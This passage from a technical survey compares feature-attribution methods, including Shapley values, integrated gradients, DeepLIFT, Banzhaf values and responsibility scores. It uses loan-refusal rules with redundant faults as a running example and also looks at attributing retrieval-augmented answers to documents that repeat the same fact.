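Zheng and Raskutti prove that a feature's smallest contribution is 0 exactly when leaving it out of the full set changes nothing, provided that *null monotonicity* holds. Under this condition, a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The applicant's coalition values under the AND rule break the condition, since high debt adds nothing by itself but triggers a refusal once the short history is present. Both faults then get 0 although both are necessary. The condition is more plausible for the average accuracy of predictions across a dataset, which is the main use they have in mind. In their simulations with 20 features and 3,000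 cases, the method chose features more accurately and more consistently than leaving out one feature at a time.

The table shows each method's result for the applicant with a short history and two debt columns, either of which is enough to count as high debt.

| Method | OR rule: history; debt | AND rule: history; debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each column | 1/3; 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3; 1/6 and 1/6 |
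| Shapley values added afterward | 1/3; 2/3 | 2/3; 1/3 |
| Debt columns as one player | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2; 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/2; 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2; 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Largest contribution | 1; 1 and 1 | 1; 1 and 1 |
| Smallest contribution | 0; 0 and 0 | 0; 0 and 0 |

Only the first two methods give different scores under the two rules, and they do so only because the bank stored the debt twice.

### Testing explanations as two features converge

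Exact copies are a special case, and we might hope that an explanation changes smoothly as two features become more alike. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a way to measure this. They create a near-copy of a feature x using αx + √(1 − α²)·Z, where Z is independent noise. The new feature is pure noise at α = 0 and an exact copy at α = 1.

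They then compare two explanations. To get the first, they explain the input with both features and then delete the near-copy's score. To get the second, they merge the two features into one and explain the result. The *redundancy drift* is the average distance between the two explanations over a range of α values up to 1. The reliability score is 1/(1 + drift), so a method with no drift scores 1.

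SHAP had drifts of 0.91 on brain recordings, 0.76 on activity-recognition data and 0.98 on Norwegian electricity demand, which give reliability scores of about 0.52, 0.57 and 0.51. The integrated gradients method had reliability scores of about 0.50 on all three. Randomly generated explanations had drifts between 5.6 and 31.8. A method that Sengupta and colleagues favor had a drift of exactly 0 on every dataset, but they acknowledge that the way it is constructed guarantees this.

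The test favors giving full credit to both a feature and its near-copy. It deletes the near-copy's score instead of adding it to the original's, so it can penalize a method that splits 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.3, although the total is right. A method that gave 0.6 to both would do better. Sengupta and colleagues point out that a method can also get a perfect score by giving the same useless explanation for every input. The published figures need some caution because one of the drifts in a related test is negative, which is impossible for an average distance.

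### Documents that repeat the same fact

Redundant features also occur when a language model answers a question from documents retrieved by a search. Here the features are passages of text, and a common way to find which passages support an answer is to remove each one in turn and see if the answer changes. This is the but-for test, so it should fail when two passages state the same fact.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents such as financial reports. They found that about one in five asked for a fact that also appeared somewhere other than its officially listed location. In one document, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appeared in a chart and a sentence on both page 7 and page 34.

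They then gave four models six pages at a time and covered parts of the text. When the fact had a copy, 76 to 94 percent of correct answers stayed correct with only the listed location covered, compared with 20 to 53 percent with every known copy covered. Between 41 and 56 percent stayed correct in the first test but not the second, so these answers depended on the fact but not on the listed location. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and some answers stayed correct in both tests because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

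The same experiment showed clear dilution when Yuan and colleagues applied ContextCite, which removes random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results. When the fact had copies, the listed passage scored about a third as much as a listed passage that was the only source. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source. The listed passage's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so a reader who checked only the top ten could easily have missed it.

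Yuan and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles grouping. They had a model search for other passages that state the same fact, then covered all of them together. For three of the models, this closed 78 percent of the gap between covering one location and covering every known copy. But even after a reviewer corrected the list of known copies, the search had found only 55 percent of the pages that contained one. Covering every passage with a matching number or phrase worked at least as well, but hid about three times as much of the page, much of it unrelated.

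Shapley values avoid giving repeated passages a score of 0. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of ten sentences about the dose of a painkiller, where two give the new dose and two name the officer who set it. When sentences were removed one at a time, these four scored between −0.1 and 0.1, close to the −0.1 to 0 for irrelevant sentences, such as those about hallway lighting. The Shapley values of the same four sentences were between 0.5 and 0.8. On ordinary test questions, however, the two methods were almost equally good at ranking useful sentences above useless ones, with accuracies of 78.4 and 77.9 percent on one benchmark and 77.3 percent for both on another. The failure of one-at-a-time removal may not matter much when few passages are true duplicates.

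Identical content doesn't guarantee equal credit either. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) gave a model two near-duplicate documents about a greeting in an invented country. The first document got more credit, and swapping the documents swapped the scores. The coalition value was the probability of the model's original answer, and that answer's wording also followed the first document, so the extra credit may reflect which document the model drew on. Nematov and colleagues add that the coalition values alone did not distinguish duplicates from documents that each supplied half of the answer, since in both cases one document scored high and the other slightly lower.

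If the purpose is to pay publishers, splitting credit among duplicates is reasonable, because the answer needed the fact only once. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides an answer into key points and values a set of sources by the best support any of them gives to each point. Two equally good sources for a point get half the credit each, and if one supports it at 1.0 and the other at 0.8, they get 0.6 and 0.4. But this is an OR rule, so a publisher who posted the same page at two addresses would get 2/3 of the credit, instead of half, for a point that one rival supported equally well, unless someone recognized the two pages as one source.

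## How gradient methods divide credit

The Shapley calculations so far have switched whole features on and off. When a model's output varies smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's usually does, we can instead measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly, which takes less computation. This rate of change is the *gradient* of the output with respect to that input, and software can compute it for every input of a network in a single backward pass. A gradient is in effect a but-for test on a very small change, and it has the same problem with redundant features.

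### Saturation

To take gradients of the bank's rules, we need versions that accept values between 0 and 1. Let x1 stand for high debt and x2 for a short history. The formula x1 + x2 − x1·x2 matches the OR rule whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, and x1·x2 matches the AND rule.

The gradients of the smooth OR are 1 − x2 for debt and 1 − x1 for history, so both are 0 for an applicant with both faults. The gradients of the smooth AND are x2 and x1, so both are 1 for the same applicant. These match the but-for test's results for the two rules.

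Machine learning researchers call the first result *saturation*, because the output no longer responds to further change in the inputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with an example philosophers would call overdetermination. A small network adds two inputs and caps the total at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, and both gradients are 0.

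Gradients can also miss a cause that the but-for test finds. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, although returning the input to 0 would return the output to 0. Similarly, if a bank rejects applicants with debt ratios above 50 percent, an applicant with a ratio of 80 percent and no other faults is refused because of the debt. The bank would still refuse the loan if the ratio were 79 percent. With a hard cutoff like this, the gradient is 0 for almost every applicant.

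A common variant, *gradient times input*, multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. This estimates how far the output would fall if the input went to 0, assuming the gradient stays constant. It doesn't fix saturation, since a gradient of 0 still gives a credit of 0. Under the AND rule it gives each fault a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although the output for this applicant is only 1 higher than for someone with neither fault.

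*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows the same kind of overcounting in a company's accounts. The company's spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, but spending rises by only 86.

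### A ranking that depends on the clock

Gradients also depend on the units of the inputs. Urbaniak and colleagues show this with the *Differential Causal Effect*, the gradient of the expected outcome when someone sets a variable to slightly different values. In their example, an applicant's credit limit rises with age along an S-shaped curve and varies slightly with the time of day they apply.

With time in hours, the time of application had a larger effect than age at most of the combinations they checked. Age had the larger effect only in a narrow band where the limit rises fastest. Measuring time in minutes instead reduced its effect by a factor of about 60 and almost eliminated its lead over age. Their own method, which compares outcomes over a range of alternative values, gave age the larger effect, by about 100 to 69 in hours and 98 to 67 in minutes.

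Urbaniak and colleagues say the two methods don't compete directly, because one estimates a rate of change and the other estimates responsibility. The problem with units is also easy to fix by multiplying each gradient by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. Switching to minutes then makes the gradient 60 times smaller and the difference 60 times larger, so the product stays the same. The narrow band is a deeper problem, because it is another case of saturation. Once the curve has flattened, age gets almost no credit, even though it accounts for most of the applicant's limit.

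### Adding up gradients along a line

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids saturation by looking at gradients before the output flattens. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference case.
2. Draw a straight line from the reference to the case you want to explain, so that every input covers the same fraction of its total change at the same time.
3. Calculate the gradients at many points along the line.
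4. For each input, average its gradients and multiply by its total change.

In symbols, if the reference is r and the explained case is x, the credit for input i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − r(i)) × ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) at the point r + t(x − r) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The credits add up exactly to the gap between the two outputs, so the method satisfies efficiency. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues find that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the gap.

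For the applicant with both faults and a faultless reference, both inputs equal t at every point on the line:

| t | OR output | OR gradient for each fault | AND output | AND gradient for each fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 under the OR rule and rises steadily from 0 to 1 under the AND rule. It averages 1/2 under both rules, so each fault gets 1/2. Integrated gradients therefore gives credit that the plain gradient misses because of saturation, but unlike the plain gradient, it doesn't distinguish between the two rules. In the company's accounts, it gives about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

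The Shapley values are also 1/2 each, because averaging the gradient over t is equivalent to averaging over the orders in which the faults could be added. If t is the probability that each fault is present, independently of the other, then the smooth OR and AND give the probability of refusal, and the gradient for a fault is the probability that adding it changes the outcome. That probability is 1 − t under the OR rule, where the other fault must be absent, and t under the AND rule, where the other must be present. As Sun and Sundararajan note, Guillermo Owen showed that any cooperative game has a smooth version of this kind, for which the straight-line method gives the game's Shapley values.

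A recent variant, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), does separate the two rules. It averages over many reference cases along the same line, which amounts to giving more weight to the gradients near the explained case. If the references are evenly spread, each fault gets 1/6 under the OR rule and 1/3 under the AND rule. The credits now add up to the applicant's output minus the average output along the line. That average is higher under the OR rule, which reaches most of its final output early, so there is less credit to divide.

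### The feature that moves the output first

Whether integrated gradients matches the Shapley values depends on how the model behaves when its inputs are between 0 and 1. A model that outputs min(1, 2·x1 + x2) follows the OR rule when both inputs are either 0 or 1, because either fault alone brings the output to 1. At the point (t, t) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output is 3t until it reaches the cap at t = 1/3. The gradients are 2 and 1 up to that point and 0 afterward. Integrated gradients therefore gives 2/3 to debt (x1) and 1/3 to history (x2), while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

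Replacing the 2 with 99 changes the shares to 0.99 and 0.01. The bank would make the same decision for every possible applicant, but a short history would get almost no credit even though it would still be enough for refusal. The shares change only because of how the model treats applicants with a third or a hundredth of a fault. No such applicants exist, so a real applicant has no reason to care how the model treats them.

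For inputs that really are continuous, the shares can be even more lopsided. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two risk scores, max(x1, x2), with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9. Because x1 is larger all along the line, its gradient is always 1 and x2's is always 0, so integrated gradients assigns them 1 and 0. Shapley values instead average each score's contribution over the two possible orders. x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, while x2 adds 0.9 or nothing, so the averages are 0.55 and 0.45. If x2 rose to 1.1, integrated gradients would assign it all the credit, while the Shapley values would change only to 0.5 and 0.6.

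Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar example with the smaller of two inputs, min(x1, x2), at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which they call the critical variable, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. They say that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Giving the first input all the credit makes sense if you want to know which input limits the output, but less sense if you want to know which inputs were necessary for the output, since lowering the second input to 0 would also have brought the output to 0.

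Lenders often use decision trees, which have hard cutoffs and therefore no useful gradients. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes how Zest AI, a credit-software company, extended the straight-line method to these models. The output changes only where the line crosses a cutoff, and the feature whose cutoff it crosses gets all the credit for the change. If the line crosses several cutoffs at once, the method divides the credit using Shapley values.

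Suppose the bank's debt limit is 50 percent and it requires at least 24 months of credit history. The applicant has a debt ratio of 80 percent and a history of 12 months, and the reference person has a ratio of 20 percent and a history of 120 months. The line from the reference person to the applicant crosses the debt limit halfway along and the history limit 89 percent of the way along. Debt therefore gets all the credit under the OR rule, where the first crossing brings about the refusal, and history gets it all under the AND rule, where the second does. If the reference person had a history of only 30 months, the line would cross the history limit first, a third of the way along, and both results would be reversed.

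The OR result looks like preemption because debt gets 1 and history gets 0, as most people would say of the staged review that stops after a failed debt check. But the order here comes from an imaginary process in which the reference applicant gradually turns into the real one. The bank may have evaluated the whole rule at once, or even checked history first. The order does carry some information, since debt crosses its limit early when the applicant is far past that limit relative to their distance from the reference. It may be reasonable to give the more extreme fault more credit, but giving it all the credit hides the fact that the other fault was enough for refusal.

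The imagined order also depends on how the data are recorded. Ward and colleagues point out that a nonlinear change to a feature's scale, such as taking its logarithm, changes the path and therefore the credit, but does not change Shapley values. Suppose the bank's file stores the square root of x1, the debt input, and the model squares it before applying the smooth rule. When the stored value is halfway to 1, x1 is a quarter of the way there, so debt lags behind history along the path. Debt's credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3 under the OR rule and rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under the AND rule. Adding a second debt column had the opposite effect, because it made debt more likely to take effect early.

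### One path or many

You can follow any path from the reference to the applicant, not just a straight line. If you add up each input's gradient as that input changes along the path, the credits still add up to the gap. When only one input changes on some stretch of the path, it gets all the credit for the change in output there. So if you change debt fully and then history, each fault's credit is its contribution in that order. Averaging these credits over all possible orders gives the Shapley values relative to that reference.

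Sun and Sundararajan describe a gradual way to move from Shapley values to integrated gradients. Their procedure splits each feature's change into small pieces and adds the pieces of all the features in a random order. As the pieces get smaller, the paths cluster around the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for reasonably well-behaved functions the average credit approaches that of integrated gradients. Both methods can therefore be seen as adding up but-for tests along a path, using a few large changes for Shapley values and a great many tiny ones for integrated gradients.

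The two methods provably agree for every choice of reference and explained case if and only if the function is a sum of terms that either depend on a single input or multiply different inputs together, with no input appearing twice in the same product. The smooth OR and AND have this form, but functions with a cap, a maximum or a minimum generally do not. Neural networks commonly contain components that are flat on one side of a threshold, so we should expect the methods to disagree on such networks.

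Mathematical arguments for the straight line do not settle these disagreements. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this condition is too weak, because a method could follow the straight line whenever two inputs have matching values and some other path when they don't. The straight line is the only choice among single-path methods if credit must also not depend on the units or zero points of the inputs. Shapley values meet the same requirements by averaging over many paths.

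Ward and colleagues make a more practical argument for the straight line. It usually stays closer to the training data, whereas marginal Shapley values rely on the unrealistic mixed cases described earlier. In their experiments with missing data, relying on those cases could make Shapley values less consistent. But the straight line can also pass through unrealistic inputs, since a point halfway between two real people can have impossible values, such as half a bankruptcy.

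### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the input being explained with its activity on a reference input. It works backward from the output, giving each neuron credit based on how much its activity differs from its reference level. Because it uses the whole difference rather than the local gradient, credit can pass through a saturated neuron.

In the network that caps x1 + x2 at 1, the sum rises by 2 between the reference and the input, but the output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT's *Rescale rule* therefore assigns a credit of 1/2 to each unit of change in the sum, so each input gets 1/2. When the cap applies to 2·x1 + x2, the sum rises by 3 and each unit gets 1/3, so x1 gets 2/3 and x2 gets 1/3. Integrated gradients gives the same shares.

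The Rescale rule also gives all the credit to one input when the network computes the minimum of two inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because both inputs matter. Their second rule, *RevealCancel*, does a small Shapley calculation inside each neuron. It separates upward from downward influences on the neuron and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups could be added.

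| Function and input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale | DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(1, 2·x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| max(x1, x2) at (1, 0.9) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

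RevealCancel matches the Shapley values for the maximum and minimum, where the two inputs push a neuron in opposite directions. The table assumes that the network computes these by comparing the inputs in a single neuron. RevealCancel does not help with 2·x1 + x2, where both inputs push the same way and so fall into the same group. Faults that are each enough for refusal would normally push the same way, so this case is more relevant to the bank. DeepLIFT can also give different credit in two networks that compute the same function, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a flaw.

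Shrikumar and colleagues tested the methods on simulated DNA sequences, each with up to three copies of either of two short patterns. One task was to detect sequences that contained both patterns (an AND rule). Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave one pattern no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the network's later layers corrected this. When a sequence contained several copies of a pattern, the copies shared its credit, much as duplicate columns do.

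Saturation may not matter much in every model. In a second test, on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and they took this as a sign that saturation was uncommon there.

They also recommend explaining a network's score before the final step that converts it to a probability. Suppose the score is x1 + x2 and a score of 0 means a probability of 0.5. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, and x1 gets credit of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although x1 has doubled. Explaining the score instead gives each input credit of 100. As with the bank's points score, the redundancy disappears because the explanation is now about a different output.

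### Many reference cases

Because the line starts at the reference, a single unusual reference can determine the result. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest averaging over several references, and for DNA they used shuffled copies of the sequence they were explaining. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes *expected gradients*, which averages integrated gradients over many references by repeatedly drawing a random reference and a random point on the line from it to the input.

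With the smooth rules and the 100 applicants from earlier, this averaging gives exactly the same credit as Shapley values. With hard cutoffs, it splits credit that would otherwise all go to one feature. Suppose everyone in the reference group has a debt ratio of 20 percent, half have a history of 120 months and half have one of 30 months. Under the OR rule, debt gets all the credit in comparisons with the 120-month half and history gets all of it in comparisons with the 30-month half, so each averages 1/2. If 90 percent of the group had the 120-month history, debt would get 0.9 and history 0.1.

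Ward and colleagues observe that averaging often brings straight-line results close to Shapley values, especially if the model is nearly linear and the references are evenly spread. But in this example, the split shows only how many people in the reference group have long histories, even though both faults are equally sufficient throughout.

### Newer paths

Researchers have kept looking for better paths, mostly to reduce noise in explanations of images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys several of them. One, *guided integrated gradients*, always moves the features that currently have the smallest gradients. Under the smooth OR, the fault with the lower value has the smaller gradient, so the two faults would rise together and get 1/2 each. Under the smooth AND, the fault with the higher value has the smaller gradient. Whichever fault moved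 first would therefore reach 1 while the output stayed at 0, and the other would get all the credit, although the two play identical roles.

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) choose the path along which the output rises and falls as little as possible in total. They trained a classifier to separate two crescents of points, and its output was nearly flat except at the boundary between them. Integrated gradients gave very different credit to points in the same flat region, sometimes by assigning a large positive value to one coordinate and a large negative value to the other. With their path, all points far from the boundary got similar credit. Their method also did better than other methods in their tests on photographs.

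Salek and Enguehard add a requirement that the sizes of the attributions, ignoring their signs, must add up to the gap between the outputs at the baseline and the input. This rules out large values that cancel, but it doesn't help to divide credit under the OR rule. On any path where both faults only increase, the output never falls, so its total movement is exactly 1, the least possible. Changing debt first gives debt 1 and history 0, changing history first gives the reverse, and the straight line gives each 1/2. All three paths have this minimum movement and meet the new requirement. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the best path is not unique where the output is flat, but here it isn't unique even where the output is rising.

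Michiels and colleagues instead use causal knowledge about the features to choose a path. When an upstream feature changes, the features it influences also change, and the upstream feature gets credit for the effect of those changes on the output. In the earlier bike-rental example, the season has an influence of 0.6 on the temperature, and the model uses only the temperature. Moving the season from 0 to 1 raises the temperature to 0.6, so the season gets 0.6 of the credit and the temperature gets the remaining 0.4. These credits equal the asymmetric Shapley values.

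In a simulation with known causes, this method ranked features about as accurately as causal Shapley values did, and cut the running time from hours to minutes. Accuracy was judged against the total effect of changing each feature, including its effects through other features, so the test favored methods that credit upstream causes. This standard suits biologists who want to find the genes that control other genes, the users Michiels and colleagues have in mind. A loan applicant who wants to know which entries in the file the bank's model responded to would need only the credit that the method labels as direct.

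## Scores that do not divide a fixed total

Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all divide a fixed total, so two faults that play the same part each get 1/2, whether the bank's rule is OR or AND. Scores that don't have to add up to a fixed total can differ between the two rules.

### The argument for a fixed total

The usual reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation should account for the whole gap between the output and the reference output.
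2. It should not count any part of the gap twice.
3. The credits should therefore add up to exactly the gap.

It is reasonable to want a complete explanation. If the credits add up to 0.3 and the gap is 1, something is probably missing from the explanation. A known total also helps catch errors in an approximate calculation.

The ban on double counting makes sense only if different features supply different parts of the gap. They do in the points score, where each fault subtracts 100 points and the two together subtract 200. Crediting each fault with all 200 would count every point twice.

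A refusal under the AND rule has no such parts. Each fault was necessary for the whole refusal, since repairing either one would turn it into an approval. Giving each fault a score of 1 therefore counts nothing twice, because the scores describe two different repairs. The only mistake would be to add the scores and conclude that the total effect was two refusals.

Under the OR rule, each fault was sufficient for the whole refusal. If the score measures what a fault could have done alone, each again gets 1, and the sum again has no meaning. Some philosophers similarly argue that a gunman whose bullet was enough to kill is no less responsible because someone else also fired, so responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be shared out. Experiments described later show that ordinary people's ratings of causes do not add up to a fixed total either.

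The argument therefore works for amounts, such as points or damages owed to a farmer, but not for how necessary or sufficient each factor was. One could still divide a refusal into shares for convenience, but the shares would depend on the convention used.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a score with no fixed total, called the *degree of responsibility*. A factor that is not a cause gets 0. A cause gets 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause.

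Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote matters until five other voters switch sides and make it 6–5. Each of the 11 voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1. The scores add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second.

Under the bank's AND rule, the refusal already depends on each fault, so k is 0 and each fault gets 1. Under the OR rule, you have to repair one fault before the refusal depends on the other, so each gets 1/2. If the bank instead refuses anyone who has fault A or has both B and C, and the applicant has all three, each fault gets 1/2, because the refusal depends on A once you repair B or C, and on each of B and C once you repair A.

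A fault scores 1/m, where m is the number of repairs in the smallest plan that would reverse the decision but would fail without repairing that fault. The fewest repairs that would reverse the decision is therefore the reciprocal of the applicant's highest score. Shapley values that use a faultless person as the baseline do not show this number.

The score measures only how close a factor is to being necessary. It gives 1/2 to a gunman who could have killed the man alone, and 1 to a gunman whose bullet would have been harmless without another. The philosophers who reject fixed shares of responsibility would more naturally rank the two gunmen in the opposite order. One could match that ranking with a score based on how many other faults must be present before a given fault guarantees a refusal. Each fault would then get 1 under the OR rule and 1/2 under the AND rule. Chockler and Halpern's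 score would be more useful to an applicant deciding what to fix.

Their score can also seem too high. In a 100–99 election, each of the 100 winning voters gets 1, the same as the only voter in a 1–0 election.

### Counting every combination

*Banzhaf values*, which come from the study of voting power, also do not add up to a fixed total. Like Shapley values, they average the difference a feature makes when you add it to a set of other features. But they give equal weight to every set, while Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which the features can be added.

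Under "A or (B and C)", you can add A to four sets of faults: neither of the others, B alone, C alone, or both. Adding A triggers the refusal in the first three cases, so A gets 3/4. Adding B triggers it only when C is present and A is absent, which is one case in four, so B gets 1/4. By symmetry C also gets 1/4, and the three scores total 5/4.

Banzhaf values thus rank A first, while all three have the same degree of responsibility. In *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2020) gives a larger example of the disagreement. A database lists six network links that form three separate routes between two points, of one, two and three links. A query checks whether the points are connected. Every link has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because breaking the connection takes three deletions, one on each route. Bertossi suggests that this may be counterintuitive,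 since one link connects the points directly. The Banzhaf value is about 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link on the two-link route and 0.09 for each of the others.

The Banzhaf ordering seems more defensible. Under "A or (B and C)", A alone is enough for refusal, but B alone is not. A also matters more for planning repairs. The two shortest plans are to fix A and B or to fix A and C, so the applicant must fix A but can choose between B and C. The degree of responsibility does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the length of the shortest plan, not on whether the applicant can avoid a particular repair.

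Banzhaf values have the opposite weakness, as the table shows for applicants who have every fault each rule mentions.

| The bank refuses anyone with | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A and B | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| At least one of three | 1/3 each | 1/4 each | 1/3 each |
| At least two of three | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
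| All three | 1/3 each | 1/4 each | 1 each |
| A or (B and C) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 each |
| A and (B or C) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

Banzhaf values do not divide a fixed total, but they are still the same under OR and AND because they average over cases where the other faults are absent and cases where they are present. The degree of responsibility distinguishes the two rules because it counts changes starting from the actual applicant's case.

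### The RESP score

In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) adapt the degree of responsibility to classifiers, including those whose features have many possible values. Their score, RESP, works as follows:

1. Keep the applicant's other features fixed and redraw one feature from the population. Record how far the average output falls below the applicant's. If it falls at all, this is the feature's score.
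2. If it never falls, change one other feature in a way that leaves the refusal in place. Redraw the first feature again and divide the fall by 2.
3. If this gives 0 for every such change, change two other features and divide by 3, and so on.
4. Stop at the smallest number of other changes that gives a score above 0. If several choices of that size do, take the highest score.

These other changes are called the *contingency*. In the earlier population of 100 applicants, 40 percent have high debt and 50 percent have a short history. Under the AND rule, redrawing the applicant's debt would lead to approval 60 percent of the time, so debt scores 0.6. History likewise scores 0.5. Under the OR rule, you first have to repair the other fault, which halves the scores to 0.3 and 0.25. For the same population, the Shapley values of debt and history were 0.45 and 0.35 under the AND rule, and 0.15 each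 under the OR rule.

Averaging matters when a feature has more than two values. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an 18-year-old plumber whose loan application is rejected. He would get the loan if he were 25, or if he both earned more and lived elsewhere. The plain degree of responsibility is 1 for age and 1/2 for income. But if 25 were the only one of 50 equally likely ages that would get him the loan, age's RESP score, which averages over those ages, would be 0.02.

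Bertossi and colleagues give a similar reason for using a population. Suppose a bank refuses Alice, and its records contain one successful customer who differs from her only in being born in Luxembourg. Being born there would have reversed the decision, but her birthplace is a poor explanation for the refusal if nearly all other birthplaces would have left the decision unchanged. RESP therefore gives her birthplace a very low score.

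Because RESP stops at the first nonzero result, a feature can lose most of its score by becoming slightly more effective. Suppose that redrawing a feature alone would reverse the decision 2 percent of the time, and that redrawing it after one other change would do so 80 percent of the time. RESP gives the feature a score of 0.02. If redrawing it alone had never reversed the decision, RESP would have gone on to the second result and given it 0.4.

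### RESP and SHAP on financial data

Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP with SHAP on two datasets. The first came from a public challenge run by FICO, a credit-scoring company, and has 23 features. They trained a classifier and explained the 1,020 high-risk predictions it made on a test set of 1,975 applicants. They also compared both scores with a third explanation, taken from the model's weights.

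For each applicant, Bertossi and colleagues listed the top four features by each method and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features on both divided by the number on either. The average overlap was 0.276 between RESP and the model-based explanation, 0.213 between SHAP and the model-based explanation, and 0.263 between RESP and SHAP. They describe RESP as very close to the model-based explanation, which seems too strong, since two lists that share only two of their four features have an overlap of 0.33.

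RESP and the model-based explanation disagreed about one applicant, whose external risk estimate was 61. Raising the estimate to 81 would have reversed the prediction, but the model-based explanation ranked two records of late payments above it, even though changing either record would have made no difference. The model-based explanation measured only how much each current value counted against the applicant, while RESP also accounted for how other values would affect the prediction.

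With a contingency of at most one feature, RESP gave no explanation for 101 of the 1,020 applicants. Changing one or two features would therefore not have reversed the prediction for these applicants, about a tenth of the total. This is some evidence of how often real credit models make redundant decisions, at least with the ranges of values used here.

The second dataset contained 284,807 card transactions to be checked for fraud. Bertossi and colleagues grouped each feature's values into ranges. RESP's most common top features were much the same with 10 ranges or 500, whereas SHAP's top features became more evenly spread as the ranges got narrower. With 500 ranges, RESP's top feature was among SHAP's top four for 75 percent of the transactions classified as fraud.

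These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a fixed total, because the two methods also used different populations. RESP treated the features as independent, while SHAP used only combinations that occurred in the data. Bertossi and colleagues set them up this way because exact SHAP scores can be infeasible to calculate with independent features, and RESP rarely finds an explanation when limited to observed combinations. The largest disagreement was over the time since the applicant's last credit inquiry. RESP and the model-based explanation both ranked this feature first more often than any other, but SHAP never ranked it first. Bertossi and colleagues suspected that the population used for SHAP explained the difference.

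Researchers have since removed part of this obstacle. Bertossi's 2023 article describes efficient algorithms for exact SHAP scores on decision trees, so a comparison on such models could use independent features for both methods. RESP remains hard to calculate exactly, even when all features are binary.

### Changing what the shares divide

Marques-Silva and colleagues make a different objection to SHAP, that it can give 0 to the only feature that mattered, as illustrated earlier. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. To correct the scores, they give a coalition the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The corrected scores are still Shapley values and have a fixed total, which is now always 1.

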